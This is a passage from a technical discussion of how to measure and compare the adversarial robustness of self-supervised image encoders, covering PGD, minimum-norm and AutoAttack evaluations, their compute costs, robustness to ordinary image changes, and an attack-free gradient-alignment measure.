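These estimates are rough because each curve has only three points, including clean accuracy. There are no measurements between 0.25/255 and 1/255, where the MoCo v3 curve crosses the halfway mark, and real curves are not straight. If accuracy falls by a constant proportion instead of a constant amount, the radius is 0.28/255 for MoCo v3 and 0.16/255 for DINO. The ranking is more reliable than the values because, provided accuracy falls as the budget grows, MoCo v3's radius under this attack must be above 0.25/255 and DINO's below it.

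Dividing by clean accuracy also favours encoders with lower clean accuracy. VICReg ranks above MoCo v3 in the table, but both curves fall to 37% at about 0.35/255. VICReg ranks higher because half of its clean accuracy is a lower threshold, so clean accuracy should always appear next to the radius.

A weak attack makes the estimated radius too large, just as it makes the measured accuracy too high. BYOL's estimated radius falls from 0.30/255 to 0.16/255 when we use the 17.34% accuracy that Gupta and colleagues measured under AutoAttack at 0.25/255.

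The radius also depends on architecture. Replacing the ResNet-50 with a base-sized transformer hardly changes the radius for MoCo v3, which is then 0.36/255, but almost triples it for DINO, to 0.54/255. A comparison between a DINO transformer and a MoCo v3 ResNet would therefore mostly measure the effect of architecture.

### Measuring the radius directly

PGD fixes the budget and looks for the highest loss. A minimum-norm attack instead looks for the smallest change that causes an error:

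minimise ‖δ‖∞, subject to the network misclassifying x + δ

Some of these attacks shrink the allowed change after a success and enlarge it after a failure. This gives one distance per image, and together the distances give the whole robustness curve. Suppose a network classifies eight of ten images correctly, and the smallest changes that fool it on those eight are 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 grey levels. At a budget of 0.25 grey levels (0.25/255), it still classifies four images correctly, so its accuracy is 40%, half the clean 80%. This budget is the half-accuracy radius, which equals the median distance among the images the network classified correctly before the attack.

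PGD can produce the same distances by searching over budgets. The evaluator attacks each image at 0.5/255, then at 0.25/255 if that succeeds or 0.75/255 if it fails, and keeps halving the interval. Seven attacks locate the distance to within 0.01/255, provided it is below 1/255. The search assumes that an attack which succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger one. FGSM can overshoot and fail at a larger budget, so the search needs an attack that works reliably at every budget.

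Cinà and colleagues used a search of this kind to compare the two types of attack. Auto-PGD, although designed for a fixed budget, did as well as the best minimum-norm attacks or slightly better. Minimum-norm attacks also have settings, and *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to tune them. With any attack, each distance found is an upper bound on the size of the smallest harmful change, since the attack may have missed a smaller one.

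### What the full procedure costs

One PGD step on one image needs one gradient computation. Attacking all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with 100 steps and five restarts therefore takes

50,000 × 100 × 5 = 25 million

gradient computations for one encoder at one budget. A 20-step attack with one start takes one million. If a graphics processor manages 1,000 gradients per second, the larger attack takes about seven hours. Five budgets and eight encoders would take about 12 days.

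Most of this computation is avoidable. Images that the network misclassifies without an attack don't need to be attacked, and the attack can stop on an image as soon as it succeeds. If the network still classifies 42% of the images correctly under attack, as MoCo v3 does at 0.25/255, those images need about 11 million gradients in total, and most of the others need only a few steps each. Using 5,000 random images reduces the number of gradients by another factor of ten. At 40% accuracy, a sample of that size gives a standard error of 0.7 points, which is small enough to separate the main groups of ResNet-50s.

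AutoAttack is slower than few-step PGD. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that it took about 5.4 hours to run on 1,000 images for one large adversarially trained transformer, on a single H100. That network resists most attacks, so most images had to go through all four parts of AutoAttack. Standard encoders should take less time, because more images will be misclassified early and skip the remaining parts.

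### What a smaller study can claim

Few-step PGD can show that an encoder is fragile. If ten steps leave 3% accuracy on 1,000 random images, robust accuracy at that budget is probably no more than about 4%, allowing for sampling error. No later attack can overturn this, because the encoder still misclassifies the adversarial images already found. A short attack is therefore also enough to refute a published robustness figure that is too high.

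Accuracy under a few-step PGD attack can't show that an encoder is robust, and on its own it can't rank two encoders. A careful researcher would report that encoder A kept more accuracy than encoder B under ten-step PGD with steps of ε/4, and would give the perturbation budget, loss, starting point and software.

Running a strong attack on a subset gives better support for a ranking. Suppose PGD leaves A with 40% accuracy and B with 30%, and AutoAttack lowers these to 34% and 26% on 1,000 random images. The remaining eight-point gap is almost four standard errors, even without a paired test. An even stronger attack could reverse the order, but it would have to find many more errors on A than on B. If AutoAttack had left both at 26%, the ten-point lead under PGD would have been a result of the weak attack.

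### Do tiny white-box changes matter in use?

Someone choosing an encoder for a product may reasonably object to comparing encoders under these attacks. The informative perturbation budgets for standard encoders are often below one grey level, a change too small for an ordinary image file to store. The attacker also needs the weights of both the encoder and the head. In use, blur, bad lighting and partly hidden objects are more likely than such an attack.

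Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models on image changes with no limit on their size. They used random colour shifts, two sets of geometric masks laid over the image, objects moved to new backgrounds, common corruptions such as noise and fog, and artistic versions of the same objects. They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that the model gets wrong after the change. DINOv2-Giant had the lowest average rate, at 10.3%.

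In Parmar's tests, the same model kept only 3.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255. The two results don't conflict, because Zimmerli and colleagues measured typical performance on altered images, whereas AutoAttack searches for the worst change to each image.

DINOv2's robustness may not come from self-supervision. The average attack success rate was 28.4% for self-supervised models, 27.9% for contrastive ones (models such as CLIP, not SimCLR or MoCo) and 34.3% for supervised ones, with wide overlap. Model size mattered more. In a fit that included both model size and the amount of training data, a tenfold increase in size went with a success rate 12.5 points lower, compared with only 0.5 points for a tenfold increase in data. The fit on size alone predicts a rate of about 20% for DINOv2-Giant, which has 1.14 billion parameters. Its actual rate was ten points lower, which Zimmerli and colleagues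 attribute to its carefully selected training images, but they had no version of DINOv2 trained on unselected images to test this.

Robustness to visible changes can also be narrow. On an easy ten-class task with the heaviest mask, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 26% of images correctly and the base DINOv2 model classified 87% correctly. People scored above 93%, though only six took part. A ResNet-50 fine-tuned on similar masks matched DINOv2's 87%, but its robustness didn't carry over to masks in new colours.

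The objection is a good reason to add tests of ordinary image changes, especially when choosing an encoder for a product, but a weaker reason to drop white-box tests. Many systems use public encoders unchanged, so an attacker can download the weights and needs only a substitute for the head. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work, so their ranking doesn't measure robustness to this kind of attack.

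### Measuring robustness without an attack

Wang and colleagues proposed a measure that needs no attack, budget or labelled images. Their idea is that a robust network's gradient follows the shapes in an image, while a fragile network's gradient is scattered. The method, structural gradient alignment, works in four steps:

1. Compute one gradient of the loss for the network's own prediction on an unaltered image.
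2. Keep the signs of the gradient's entries, optionally dropping the smallest entries, and turn them into a grey picture.
3. Find the strongest edges in this picture and in the original image.
4. Score how well the two sets of edges overlap, and average the score over a few images.

One of the overlap scores is the Dice coefficient, 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|), where A and B are the sets of edge pixels. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets that share no pixels.

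Wang and colleagues tested the method on 38 systems in four groups, including image classifiers and models that answer questions about images. Using ten unlabelled photographs of faces or places, the method put 83.7% of pairs of systems in the same order as a 50-step PGD attack did. Guessing would give 50%, and the best competing measure reached 74.3%. Scrambling the positions of the gradient's entries reduced agreement to 62.1%, so the spatial pattern carries much of the information. Ranking 14 classifiers took 18 seconds.

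An error on one pair in six is acceptable for deciding which models to attack first, which is the proposed use, but too high for settling a close comparison. The scores can also rank models only within a group of similar ones, and they don't estimate robust accuracy. The new measure and PGD disagreed consistently on one transformer, which PGD ranked first of seven and the new measure usually ranked fifth. Even with the best settings for each architecture, agreement was between 78% and 91% for plain vision transformers, compared with almost 98% or more for ResNets.

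For self-supervised encoders, the main gap is the choice of models. Nearly all the systems had adversarial training, and accuracy under attack ranged from 0% to 66% among the classifiers tested at 8/255. Standard encoders such as DINO and MAE all score close to zero at that budget, so the same experiment couldn't have checked how the measure ranks them. A useful test would compute the measure for the eight ResNet-50s and compare its ranking with their ranking by accuracy under AutoAttack at about 0.25/255, where the encoders still differ by many points.
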